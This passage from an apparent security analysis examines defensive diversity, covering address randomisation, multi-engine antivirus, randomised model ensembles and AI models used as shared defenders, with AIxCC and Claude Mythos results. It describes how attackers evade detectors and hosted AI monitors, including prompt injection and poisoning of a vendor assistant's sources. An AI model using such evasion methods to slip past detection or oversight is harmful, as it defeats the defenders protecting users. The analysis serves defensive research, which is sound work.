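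The protection depends on the number of possible locations. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested a version for Linux on machines with 32-bit addresses, the most common kind at the time. In the part of memory they attacked, the system could vary only 16 of the 32 bits, which gave 65,536 possible locations. Varying the lowest 12 bits would have disrupted the division of memory into pages, and varying the top four would have made it hard to find room for large blocks of data.

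The researchers added a flaw, modelled on a real one, to the Apache web server and attacked it by guessing locations. Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, but Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout, so the researchers could rule out that location and try the next. Over ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, ranging from 29 to 810. The server could run 150 of these processes at once, so a program that handles fewer connections would take longer to break.

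The table shows how long the attack would take on average with more random bits, if the attacker kept guessing at the same speed.

| Random bits | Possible locations | Average time to break |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 hour |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 115 years |

Shacham and colleagues thought that a 32-bit machine could practically randomise at most 20 bits of a memory address without major changes to how it manages memory. They expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available, and considered moving to them the most promising solution.

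Changing the layout more often helps much less than adding random bits. With a fixed layout, the attacker can rule out each wrong location and needs about 32,768 guesses on average. If the program gets a new layout after every crash, a wrong guess rules nothing out, and the average rises to 65,536. This only doubles the attacker's work, as adding one random bit would.

An administrator could also watch for repeated crashes. But if the monitor shuts the program down after a few crashes, anyone can take the service offline by causing them, and if it tolerates some crashes, an attacker can guess slowly enough to stay under the limit. If the monitor reacts to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and finish in about two and a half days. Shacham and colleagues considered such monitors of little use, though that gives an administrator far more time to react than four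 minutes.

Even a large number of possible locations doesn't help if the program leaks an address. In the tested system, everything in one area of memory moved together, so one leaked address revealed where the rest of that area was.

### Why this does not stop evasion

Address-space randomisation changes where a program's code is in memory but not the program's outputs, which are what evasion depends on. After the changes described earlier, the invented file invoice_viewer.exe scored 0.86, just below the threshold of 0.871. A thousand machines running the same detector with different memory layouts would all compute 0.86 and let the file run. Randomisation would help against an attack on the detector's own code, such as the Witty worm, but not against a file that the detector misclassifies.

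Birman and Schneider noted the same limit for attacks on shared standards, which exploit behaviour that every version of a program is supposed to have. The low score a detector gives a particular file is part of what the program does, even though its maker didn't want it, so any change that preserves the program's function also preserves that score.

Copies of a detector therefore have to give different answers to some files. Unlike randomising addresses, this guarantees errors, because when two detectors disagree about whether a file is harmful, one of them must be wrong. Two detectors that are each right about 99% of ordinary files can disagree on at most 2% of them. The defender only needs detectors to disagree about files that an attacker has altered, which are rare in ordinary use, so ideally they would agree on nearly all other files.

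### Different sites or the same site

An organisation with several detectors can put a different one at each site, or run several at every site. Suppose there are four products, A, B, C and D, and each flags 1% of harmless files, independently of the others. A site with more than one product blocks a file if any of them flags it. The table shows the share of sites that a harmful file can enter.

| Arrangement | File gets past A only | File gets past A and B | File gets past all four | False alarms at each site |
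|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product per site | 25% | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| Two products per site, all six pairs equally common | 0% | 17% | 100% | 1.99% |
| All four products at every site | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.94% |

Using different products at different sites limits how far one bypass reaches, but doesn't make any site harder to enter. If four products are equally common, a criminal who wants many victims loses three-quarters of them. A spy who wants to enter one particular site only has to learn which product it uses. If the sites trust each other's computers, the spy can also get in through the weakest site.

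Running all four products everywhere makes it harder to find a file that evades detection. If one variant in 50 gets past each product and the results are independent, only one in 6.25 million gets past all four. But a file that does will work at every site, because every site has the same defence. An attacker can also test files by installing all four products on a spare computer or paying a testing service that already has them. If the products tend to miss the same files, the search will take far fewer than 6.25 million attempts.

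The middle row is a compromise. An attacker has to bypass two products to get into any site, and can then get into a sixth of the sites. But the organisation has to manage six combinations of products, each with about twice as many false alarms as a single product.

### What combined antivirus engines catch

In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) report the best-known test of several antivirus engines at one site. Their system sent each new program on a computer to a central service, where ten antivirus engines examined it. They tested the engines on 7,220 malicious files collected over a year, using signatures from the day after the collection ended. The ten engines together caught 98% of the files, compared with 83% for a single engine.

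The benefit is clearer for new malware. The table covers files collected in the last week. The middle column is the average over all possible groups of each size, and the last column is calculated from the miss rates of the ten individual engines.

| Engines | Files missed by all engines in the group | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 16.1% |
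| 3 | 15.2% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.006% |

Adding a second engine removed almost half of the misses, a large gain for one more licence. The last seven engines together lowered the miss rate by less than ten percentage points. By then, most of the remaining files were hard for every engine to detect, and the ten engines together missed about a thousand times as many files as ten independent engines would have. The collection grew by about 20 files a day, so the figures for the last week are probably based on fewer than 200 files.

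The choice of engines mattered as much as their number. The best group of three caught 93.6% of the last week's files, while the worst caught 69.1%, less than the best single engine (about 79%). ClamAV, a free product, caught fewer than half of these files by itself, but adding it to any one of the other nine engines improved that engine's results.

Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, collected 1,599 malicious files from decoy computers in 2008 and had the signature engines of 32 antivirus products check each file daily for about a month. No file got past all 32 engines, and at most one file was caught by all of them every time. The hardest file to detect got past 21 engines at least once.

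They also found that engines can stop detecting files they once detected. This happened with 586 files for one engine, perhaps because its maker had withdrawn signatures that caused false alarms. A second product can catch files that the first has stopped detecting, since two makers are unlikely to withdraw the same signature on the same day. In one example, two engines each missed a file on several days, but both missed it on only one of those days.

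These results probably overstate the benefit of combining engines. VirusTotal, the service that ran the engines, shares poorly detected files with antivirus companies, so the experiment helped the engines improve. Many of the files were also near copies of each other. The best engine failed on only one of the 1,599 files, so a buyer who knew which engine that was would have gained little from the other 31.

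Neither study tested files designed to evade the whole group. Even members of a much larger group can miss the same files, as about 70 products did at first with the hard files in Joyce and colleagues' collection.

### The price in false alarms

If either of two detectors can block a file, a false alarm from either one blocks a harmless file. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a harmless file is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

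| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 10% |
| Block if either flags the file | 1.99% | 1% |
| Block only if both flag the file | 0.01% | 19% |

On a machine with 20,000 harmless program files, the three rules produce about 200, 398 and 2 false alarms, respectively. If the detectors tend to raise false alarms on the same files, the second rule flags less than 1.99% of harmless files. The similarity that makes a second detector less useful against malware can therefore also reduce the number of false alarms it adds.

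A pair of detectors should also be compared with a single detector at a looser threshold. Anderson and Roth's model missed about 7% of malicious files with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and a little under 2% with a rate of 1%. Two such detectors at the strict setting would together raise false alarms on at most 0.2% of harmless files. They would miss 0.49% of malicious files if their misses were independent, and about 1.6% if shared misses were 3.25 times as common as under independence, as in the earlier example. In both cases the pair misses fewer malicious files than one detector at the loose setting, with at most a fifth of the false alarms. If the two detectors missed exactly the same files, though, the pair would miss 7%, and one detector at the loose setting would catch more.

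With more detectors, an administrator can require several to flag a file before it is treated as malicious. Oberheide and colleagues tried this with 12 harmless files that had caused false alarms in their system. Requiring two engines to flag a file reduced the false alarms to 5. Requiring four removed them all, but detection across the year's malware fell from 97.7% to 93.9%. The test does not give a false-alarm rate, because the 12 files were chosen because at least one engine had flagged them.

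That trade-off looks good against ordinary malware but is worse against an attacker who studies the system. The attacker has to get past all ten engines if one flag is enough to block a file, but only seven if the rule requires four flags, and can choose the seven easiest.

Each added engine also has to read untrusted files, so it is another program that an attacker could exploit. Oberheide and colleagues found reports of serious flaws in the products of most antivirus makers. The researchers ran each engine in its own virtual machine, which they could discard and replace if a malicious file took it over. An organisation that installs several products directly on its computers doesn't have that protection.

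### Training on each user's own data

Another way to make detectors differ is to train each one on different examples. The programmer Paul Graham proposed this for spam filters in his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*. His filter counted how often each word appeared in a user's spam and in their legitimate mail, and used the counts to estimate the probability that a new message was spam. Graham, who wrote about the programming language Lisp, received a lot of legitimate mail that mentioned it and no spam that did. He compared such words to a password for sending him mail.

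To get past a filter like this, a spammer has to learn what a particular person's mail is like. The spammer can't learn this from a test account with the same software, because that account has different mail and so different word counts. Studying each recipient separately would take too much work for someone who sends millions of messages.

Personal training need not reduce accuracy, and may improve it. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than five spam messages in a thousand with no false alarms, although he was testing it on his own mail. The drawbacks are mostly practical. A new user has no mail to learn from and has to start with a common filter, which a spammer can study. The maker also cannot check a million personal filters for false alarms before customers use them.

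Personally trained filters may also differ less than they seem to. Lowd and Meek's lists of words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked even when the attacker had not tested the filters. Most people's legitimate mail contains such words, so the same lists would probably work against many personal filters. Personal training protects best against short lists of unusually good words, which differ from person to person.

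Training a separate malware detector on each company's harmless programs would help less, because people's programs are more alike than their messages. Millions of computers run the same browsers and office software, so detectors trained at different companies would learn much the same things. They would differ most at companies that write their own software.

### Adding a secret key

In 2006, Ke Wang, Janak Parekh and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University presented Anagram, a detector with which they tried to add the replaceable secret that ordinary detectors lack. Anagram monitors traffic to a server, learns which short byte sequences normally occur, and flags messages that contain too many unfamiliar ones. An attacker can try to evade such a detector by padding a malicious message with normal-looking material until the unfamiliar part is a small share of it.

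In the randomised version of Anagram, a secret pattern divides each message into parts, and the detector examines the parts separately. The attacker can no longer be sure where to put the padding. If most of it falls in one part, another part may consist almost entirely of unfamiliar sequences and set off the alarm. An attacker who installs a private copy of the software can study how it works but does not know the target's pattern.

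This kind of secret is weaker than a cipher key because an attacker may be able to learn it one piece at a time, whereas testing a guessed cipher key does not reveal whether half of it is right. Suppose a detector examines a secret half of the 1,000 positions in a message. If the attacker can find out with one test per position whether the detector examines it, 1,000 tests reveal the whole secret, even though there are about 2.7 × 10^299 ways to choose the half, far too many to try.

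The pattern stays secret longer if the attacker never sees the detector's verdicts. A detector that silently alerts an administrator reveals much less than one that visibly blocks a message. The site can also change the pattern regularly, so the attacker has to start again.

An attacker may not need the secret key. Anyone can test versions of a message against a thousand patterns on a private copy of the detector and look for one that passes with most of them. If a version passes with 70% of all patterns, it will get into about 70% of the sites that chose their patterns at random. The key still limits the damage and gives the other 30% of sites a chance to raise the alarm.

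Examining a message in parts can also reduce accuracy. Each part contains less evidence than the whole message, so a harmless message with one unusual passage is more likely to look suspicious. The defender has to accept these false alarms or raise the threshold, which makes evasion easier.

### Choosing a model at random

A detector can also keep several models and choose one at random for each input. This can still work if the attacker knows all the models, as long as the attacker can't predict which one will be chosen. To succeed reliably, the attacker needs an input that fools every model the detector might use.

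Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat the problem as a game between a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who alters its inputs. They prove that if the attacker has even a small reason to avoid unnecessary changes, the defender can never settle on one fixed classifier, because whenever the defender adapts to the best attack, a different attack becomes the best one. They also show that an attack designed to work on every classifier is less effective than one tailored to a single classifier. The proof does not establish the size of this difference, which may be too small to matter to an attacker.

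They then built a mixture of two image classifiers. They trained the first on altered images so that it would resist attack, and the second on images made to fool the first. For each new image, the system randomly chose the first model with 80% probability and the second with 20%. On a standard collection of small photographs, the mixture classified 80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83% for a single hardened model. Under attack, the mixture classified 55% correctly, compared with 42% for the single model.

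The 13-point gain in accuracy under attack, which would have justified losing three points of ordinary accuracy, disappeared under a better attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the test had used an attack poorly suited to mixtures. The attack searched for a change to the input that raised the average error signal of the two models. If opposite changes fool the two models, their signals can cancel out, and the search may find nothing even though each model is easy to fool.

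Their own attack works on the models one at a time and keeps a change only if the mixture does no better than before. They trained a similar mixture, which appeared to be right 61.1% of the time under the old attack. Under the new one it was right 40.7% of the time, less than the 45.7% achieved by always using its first model, which was hardened. The mixture also did worse than the single hardened model with four other network designs and on three other image collections.

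They found something similar with three models that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each model correctly classified about 87% of the images made to fool one of the others, so attacks seemed to transfer poorly. But choosing one of the three at random gave the right answer only 14.9% of the time under the new attack. Attacks made for one model may rarely work on another even when attacks that work on several at once are easy to find. A buyer who tests whether an existing bypass of product A works on product B therefore does not learn whether someone could build a bypass of both.

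### When random choice helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two models helps. Let a and b be the shares of inputs that an attacker can alter to fool the first and the second model. Let c be the share for which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same altered input. Random choice beats the better of the two models only if

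c > |a − b|.

The best policy is then to use each model half of the time, and the attacker succeeds on a share

(a + b − c) / 2

of inputs. This can never be less than half the failure rate of the worse model. Pinot and colleagues' method produces a second model that an attacker can always fool, so the difference between a and b is large and the condition is hard to meet. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that c is rarely large in practice, because changes that fool one model often fool another.

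Suppose an attacker can alter 40% of malicious files to get past detector A, and the same 40% to get past detector B, but for half of these files no single version gets past both. Then a and b are both 40%, c is 20%, and choosing a detector at random reduces misses from 40% to 30%. The table compares this with fixed rules, assuming that each detector raises false alarms on 1% of harmless files, independently of the other.

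| How the product uses A and B | Altered files missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 40% | 1% |
| A or B at random | 30% | 1% |
| Block if either flags the file | 20% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag the file | 40% | 0.01% |

The random rule has the same results as using each of the last two rules half of the time, so that the product sometimes blocks any file that either detector flags and sometimes blocks only files that both flag. At least one of these two fixed rules is therefore as good as the random one, whatever value a buyer puts on a miss compared with a false alarm.

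This is an example of a general result. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when there are only two labels, such as harmful and harmless, for any random classifier there is a fixed one that does at least as well. For a mixture of models, the fixed classifier can be a weighted vote among them. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) concludes that randomisation can play a crucial role when there are more than two labels. The result for more than two labels is little help to a malware detector, because an attacker who wants a file to run cares only whether the product blocks it.

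Random choice still has two practical advantages. It runs one model per file instead of all of them, which matters on a small device. It may also suit a buyer who cannot accept more than 1% false alarms. In the table, the fixed rules within that limit miss 40% of the altered files, while random choice misses 30%. Adjusting the detectors' thresholds might produce a fixed rule that performs equally well.

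### Repeated attempts and many machines

These results give the success rate of a single attempt. An attacker who can try again gains a lot from a random choice, because a fixed detector that blocks an altered file once will block it every time. If the file gets past one of two models and the product picks between them at random for each attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 97%.

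A product can avoid this by making the random choice in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a method that draws a set of random choices once and then always takes a majority vote among them. With enough draws, the fixed vote is likely to resist attack about as well as the original random classifier. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can make, so an increase from a thousand possible changes to a million roughly doubles the number of draws.

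If the maker makes the random choice once for all customers, they all have the same detector again, and an attacker can study it on a private copy. If each machine instead makes its own random choice and keeps it, the machines differ from each other, and repeated attempts against one machine do not help the attacker. This amounts to using different detectors at different sites, but with only one product to buy and maintain.

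For a widely used product, the greatest benefit of randomising models may be that attacks become visible. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 machines a file that fools one of two models. If every machine uses that model, the file enters all of them and no detector raises an alarm. If each machine has picked a model at random, the file enters about 5,000 and the rest block it. The maker then has thousands of copies to study and can send a signature to everyone. The benefit disappears if the attacker finds a file that fools both models, which is easier with private copies of them.

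### Evidence from malware detectors

Most experiments on random choice used images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Malware has to keep working after the changes, so results may differ. The 2023 study *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* tested several defences that switch between models or configurations, on both Android and Windows malware. Attackers who adapted still evaded detection at high rates, by practising on substitute models or by querying the detectors. They could also discover some of the settings the defences were meant to hide. The unpredictability made attacks harder to plan, but the models still shared too many weaknesses.

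Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that it is more promising to pair detectors so that changes that help an attacker evade one make the other harder to evade. Their second detector looks for unusual files, and against one version of it, larger changes sometimes worked less well than smaller ones. Such a pair has a larger c in the formula above. Two classifiers trained on similar files to do the same job don't create this conflict for the attacker. However, the advantage did not appear with every version of the second detector.

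## AI models as uniform defenders

Malware classifiers score files. General-purpose AI models now do broader defensive work, such as sorting security alerts, reviewing code for flaws and writing patches. If many organisations use the same model for this work, they will share its errors, much as Cylance's customers shared the errors of one neural network.

### What AI defenders do now

Security software often raises more alerts than an organisation's staff can investigate, so someone has to triage them, or decide which to investigate first. Ghanem says AI already drives triage, intrusion detection and malware classification, but gives no figures on how many organisations rely on it.

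There are better figures for code review. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. By May 22, 2026, outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. If the same share of the rest are real, there are about 19,000 more, but the firms may have checked the most convincing reports first.

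The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports but had applied only 97 fixes, about 6%. Anthropic explains on its public page about these disclosures that outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report. Many confirmed flaws have not reached the maintainers because there are too few people to do this work.

The best controlled test of AI patching is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran with a federal health research agency. Seven systems reached the final in August 2025, where they searched open-source software for flaws and patched them without human help. *SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park et al., 2026), reports that each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model access for about 143 hours of work. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most were modelled on old flaws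 but newly written for the competition, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training.

The table combines results from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
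| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |

All the percentages are shares of the planted flaws. DARPA's announcement at one point describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems found, and Ghanem repeats this, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. These results suggest that AI defenders can do useful work quickly and cheaply. However, an organisation that ran only one of the seven systems would probably have found fewer flaws than all seven did together.

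Every system ran fuzzers alongside its language models. Fuzzers are programs that feed large numbers of inputs to software and check for crashes. In five of the systems, language models also wrote inputs meant to trigger a particular flaw. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to submit an input that made the software misbehave, so a false report from a model was not enough.

### How many defenders share a model

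The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Similarly, all seven teams in the AI Cyber Challenge received credits for models from the same three companies: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Claude Mythos Preview is an even clearer case of concentration. According to Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly and instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike. Several companies whose products protect other people's computers therefore received the same model at about the same time.

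But these companies may not rely on the models they have access to, because they can also use other models and tools. None of these sources includes a count of the defenders that depend on each model, so the evidence shows that there are few suppliers but not that most defenders are alike.

### The argument in five premises

The 2003 argument about Windows can be adapted to AI defenders:

1. Many sites use the same AI model to decide what is harmful.
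2. Attackers can run that model, or a close relative of it.
3. By searching in private, attackers can find inputs that the model misjudges.
4. Those inputs also work at the other sites.
5. Defenders repair the model too late to prevent most of the harm.

If all five are true, an attacker can search privately for an input that gets past the model, then use it at many sites. The input might be a file, a code change, a log entry or a prompt injection, which is outside text that a model mistakenly treats as an instruction. An older classifier only computes a score from such text, but a language model may follow it.

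Bengio and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. They warn that widespread reliance on a few models "creates single points of failure", because a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it and harm several sectors at once. They add that separately developed models may share weaknesses, since they seem to process information in similar ways. Their report, a review of existing research on AI in general, supports the premises about shared models and slow repair but doesn't measure how often one attack defeats many AI defenders.

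### Differences between sites

The same model can be part of very different defenders. One site may tell it to flag anything unusual, while another may ask only about stolen passwords. The model also reads different logs at each site and may have different tools for investigating an alert. Such differences can matter a lot. Attackers had to adapt their exploit for the PHP flaws to each kind of server.

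Small changes to a model's input can change its output. Ghanem cites a study by Saad Ullah and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 whether pieces of code contained flaws. Trivial renaming changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. An input that gets past such a model at one site may therefore be caught at another, where the surrounding text is different.

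Unstable verdicts also help attackers by giving them more ways to change a verdict. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may give more stable verdicts. A more stable model would be harder to fool, but an input that did fool it would be more likely to work wherever the model is deployed.

This objection is weakest when organisations buy a finished product, because the vendor may give every customer the same model, instructions and tools, so that only their data differ.

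Even the data may come from a common source. *SoK*, a survey of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which an electricity company uses a vendor's AI assistant to investigate incidents. The assistant reads manuals, incident reports and the vendor's security notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action to an operator short of time. If several electricity companies used the same corrupted source, their assistants could all make the same recommendation, even if each company had written its own instructions.

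### Records of an attacker's queries

A hosted model runs only on its maker's servers. To test inputs on it, an attacker has to send them to the maker, who can record and limit the queries, as with a hosted detector. The premise that attackers can search in private is therefore false for hosted models, unless attackers can find a substitute model to test on.

Records are less useful if attackers and honest users send similar queries. A security tester may ask a model to examine hundreds of malicious programs, and so may a criminal who wants to know which ones it misses. Ghanem makes the related point that an AI system that can find and exploit flaws when testing software can do the same in an attack.

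Attackers can also practise on a model related to the hosted one, such as an open-weight model trained on its outputs. The shared-teacher experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that models trained this way can pick up common weaknesses. But those experiments measured how alike the students became, not whether an attack found on a student also worked on its teacher, so it is unclear how much practising on a student would help.

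Restricting access is a stronger protection than recording queries. When only about 50 organisations had Claude Mythos Preview, most attackers could not query it. This advantage may be brief, since by November 2026 Echo was able to include a later Mythos model in its test.

### Searching the model first

Defenders can look for the same misjudgements that attackers look for, and correct them before release. The maker of a model has an advantage over attackers because it can examine the model's internal workings, start earlier and usually spend more on computing.

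But the attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the maker has to remove nearly all of them. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate weaknesses and an attacker's search has a 1% chance of finding each one that remains.

| Weaknesses removed before release | Weaknesses left | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 90% | 100 | 63% |
| 99% | 10 | 10% |
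| 99.9% | 1 | 1% |

Removing 90% of the weaknesses still leaves the attacker with a better than even chance. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because they are calculated as if every weakness were equally hard to find. The maker will tend to find the easy ones first, and an attacker would probably have found many of those too. How much this helps depends on how similar the two searches are. In Echo's test, most of the flaws turned up in only one of three searches of the same code.

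The table also assumes that the maker can remove the weaknesses it finds. Makers of learned detectors have often blocked particular inputs without correcting the underlying error. In that case, searching first removes only the examples the maker found.

### Random answers

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different verdicts on the same input. Ghanem reports that each of the eight models in Ullah and colleagues' study gave inconsistent verdicts on the same code. An attack that works once may therefore fail the next time, even at the same site.

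Suppose a model misses a harmful input in 70% of its runs. If 1,000 sites each run the model once, the input gets past about 700 of them and sets off an alarm at the other 300. As with randomised detectors, the maker learns about the attack from the alarms. A site can also run the model several times and raise an alarm if any run flags the input, but this will also produce more false alarms.

| Chance that one run misses the input | Chance that three runs all miss it | Chance that ten runs all miss it |
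|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

Repeated runs work well against inputs that the model misses only some of the time, but an attacker with private access to the model can look for inputs that it misses more consistently. An input that one run misses 70% of the time would get past 20 runs in a row less than once in a thousand tries. If an input gets past 20 runs, the model probably misses it nearly always, so neither randomness nor a few extra runs will protect other sites that use the same model.

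### One repair for everyone

The maker of a hosted model can fix it for all customers at once, as Cylance did with the scoring on its own servers. If the fix comes early enough, the attacker may earn less from the attack than it cost.

The repair can't begin until someone notices the problem. When an AI model wrongly dismisses an alert, the record looks like those of thousands of correct dismissals. A criminal who found a way to evade the model would not announce it, unlike the researchers who bypassed Cylance's product.

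General-purpose models may also be harder to repair than antivirus classifiers. Correcting a misjudgement may require retraining, which can change how the model performs other tasks. Bengio and colleagues write that when one model serves many sectors, its developer struggles to track all its uses, let alone test them before release. They add that repairs after deployment disrupt operations and that current measures have limited effect. A developer that retrains a model to triage alerts better may therefore unknowingly make it worse at a task another customer needs.

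### When anyone can download the model

Two of these objections fail for open-weight models. No company records what attackers do with a copy of the model on their own computers. IISD, a Canadian policy institute, notes in its summary of the Safety Report that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

The maker of an open-weight model also cannot centrally repair the copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but each organisation has to learn of that version, test it and install it, like the owners of the web servers that stayed vulnerable after PHP's patch. A product vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can still repair it for all its customers, but attackers can go on studying the same model in private.

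Randomness also gives less protection when an attacker has a private copy of the model. Running each candidate input 20 times on that copy takes only more computing time, while doing so on a hosted model produces 20 times as many queries for the maker to notice.

Differences between sites still help, because an attacker who downloads a model does not learn the instructions and data that a particular organisation gives it. Open-weight models can also make sites less alike, since an organisation can train its own copy further. But Ghanem lists a shared base model among the things that let attacks transfer, so two copies with different extra training may still share many weaknesses.

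Defenders can also search an open-weight model for weaknesses before they use it, and outside researchers can help them without the maker's permission. This objection is as strong for open-weight models as for hosted ones, except that each organisation has to install the improvements itself.

The five-premise argument is therefore strongest when many sites buy the same product, built on the same open-weight model and given the same instructions. It is much weaker for a hosted model that few people can use and each customer sets up differently. An organisation that cannot send its data to another company may still have good reason to choose an open-weight model.

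### One model family as builder, defender and tester

An organisation can also run into problems when it uses one family of models to write a program, review it for flaws and test it. Each step is supposed to catch mistakes that the others miss, but Ghanem argues that models from one family will tend to overlook the same flaws. A model that often writes a certain kind of faulty code probably treats that code as normal, and a related model that reviews it may do the same.

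Littlewood and Miller's formula for programs made by two methods also applies to a builder and a checker. If the checker does worst on the tasks where the builder makes the most mistakes, more flaws escape than if the two failed independently.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs that each have a flaw, and the checker misses 20% of flaws from other sources. At that rate, the expected number of misses is 20. If the checker misses 50, Ghanem's ratio of observed to expected failures is 50/20, or 2.5.

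There is some evidence that models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Ghanem cites a study by Norbert Tihanyi and colleagues of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. In another study, Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models brought less than half the improvement expected if the models had failed independently.

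Both studies compare builders with other builders rather than comparing a builder with the model that checks its work. Ghanem acknowledges this gap and calls the central claim a hypothesis, because nobody has directly measured whether the builder, defender and tester fail together.

The proposed test uses a collection of programs with known flaws, some written by the builder and some from elsewhere, along with programs that have no flaws. Each checker would examine every program, and researchers would divide its miss rate for the builder's flaws by its miss rate for the others. They would do this for checkers from the builder's family, models from other companies, and conventional tools that apply fixed rules, and report the results for each kind of flaw separately. Ghanem would consider the hypothesis refuted if the ratios for checkers from the builder's family were statistically indistinguishable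 from 1 for every kind of flaw.

A ratio above 1 would not confirm it on its own, because the builder's own flaws may be subtler than those from elsewhere and harder for any checker to find. Suppose a checker from the same family has a ratio of 2.5, and one from an unrelated family has a ratio of 2.3. Most of the excess would then come from the difficulty of the flaws, not from the shared family. The comparison between families is therefore the most informative part of the test.

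Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee independence either. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem suggests that reviewers write down their own judgement before seeing the model's, and tests whether they are still paying attention by occasionally giving them known flaws.

Ghanem would also limit what a model may do without approval. The limits would depend on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how quickly someone has to act, whether an independent check exists, and whether attackers can influence the inputs. For example, a model could block a suspicious connection by itself if the block expired automatically, but a person would have to approve changes to code that handles passwords.

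Under these rules, a model could rank alerts without human approval, because ranking changes nothing on the network. That seems too permissive for a model that many sites share. Attackers cause some of the alerts and can influence what they contain, and analysts may never look at an alert near the bottom of a long list. Ghanem's own criteria allow full autonomy only where attackers have little influence over the inputs.

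### Checks with different blind spots

The checker can be a deterministic analyser instead of another AI model. A deterministic analyser applies fixed rules and gives the same answer every time. Some analysers inspect code without running it, while others, called sanitisers, monitor a running program and report when it uses memory incorrectly. Their results do not depend on whether a language model classifies the code as normal.

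Ghanem sees the weakness of these tools as limited coverage rather than a lack of independence. An analyser finds only the kinds of flaw that its makers wrote rules for, and it cannot detect that a program lets the wrong employee read a file unless someone has specified who should have access. A fuzzer can find inputs that crash a program but may miss those that make it leak data without crashing.

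A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for all inputs of a certain kind, so it can cover much more than a set of tests. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing such proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. The same model can therefore write both the program and the proof without being able to approve its own mistakes.

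In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published the results of a large project in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, as described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The work covered 239 test programs, each of which passes inputs to part of a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, each program finishes normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks.

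A fuzzer can try only a tiny share of those inputs, since the number of possible files of that size has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found flaws that people had missed for years and patched some of them, so some of the proofs apply to corrected code. The project took a few weeks.

### What the proofs leave out

The October proofs apply to the 239 test programs under stated conditions. Library code that those programs never use may still have flaws. Each program runs one task at a time, so the proofs do not cover errors that arise only when tasks interfere with each other. The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of how Linux and the processor behave.

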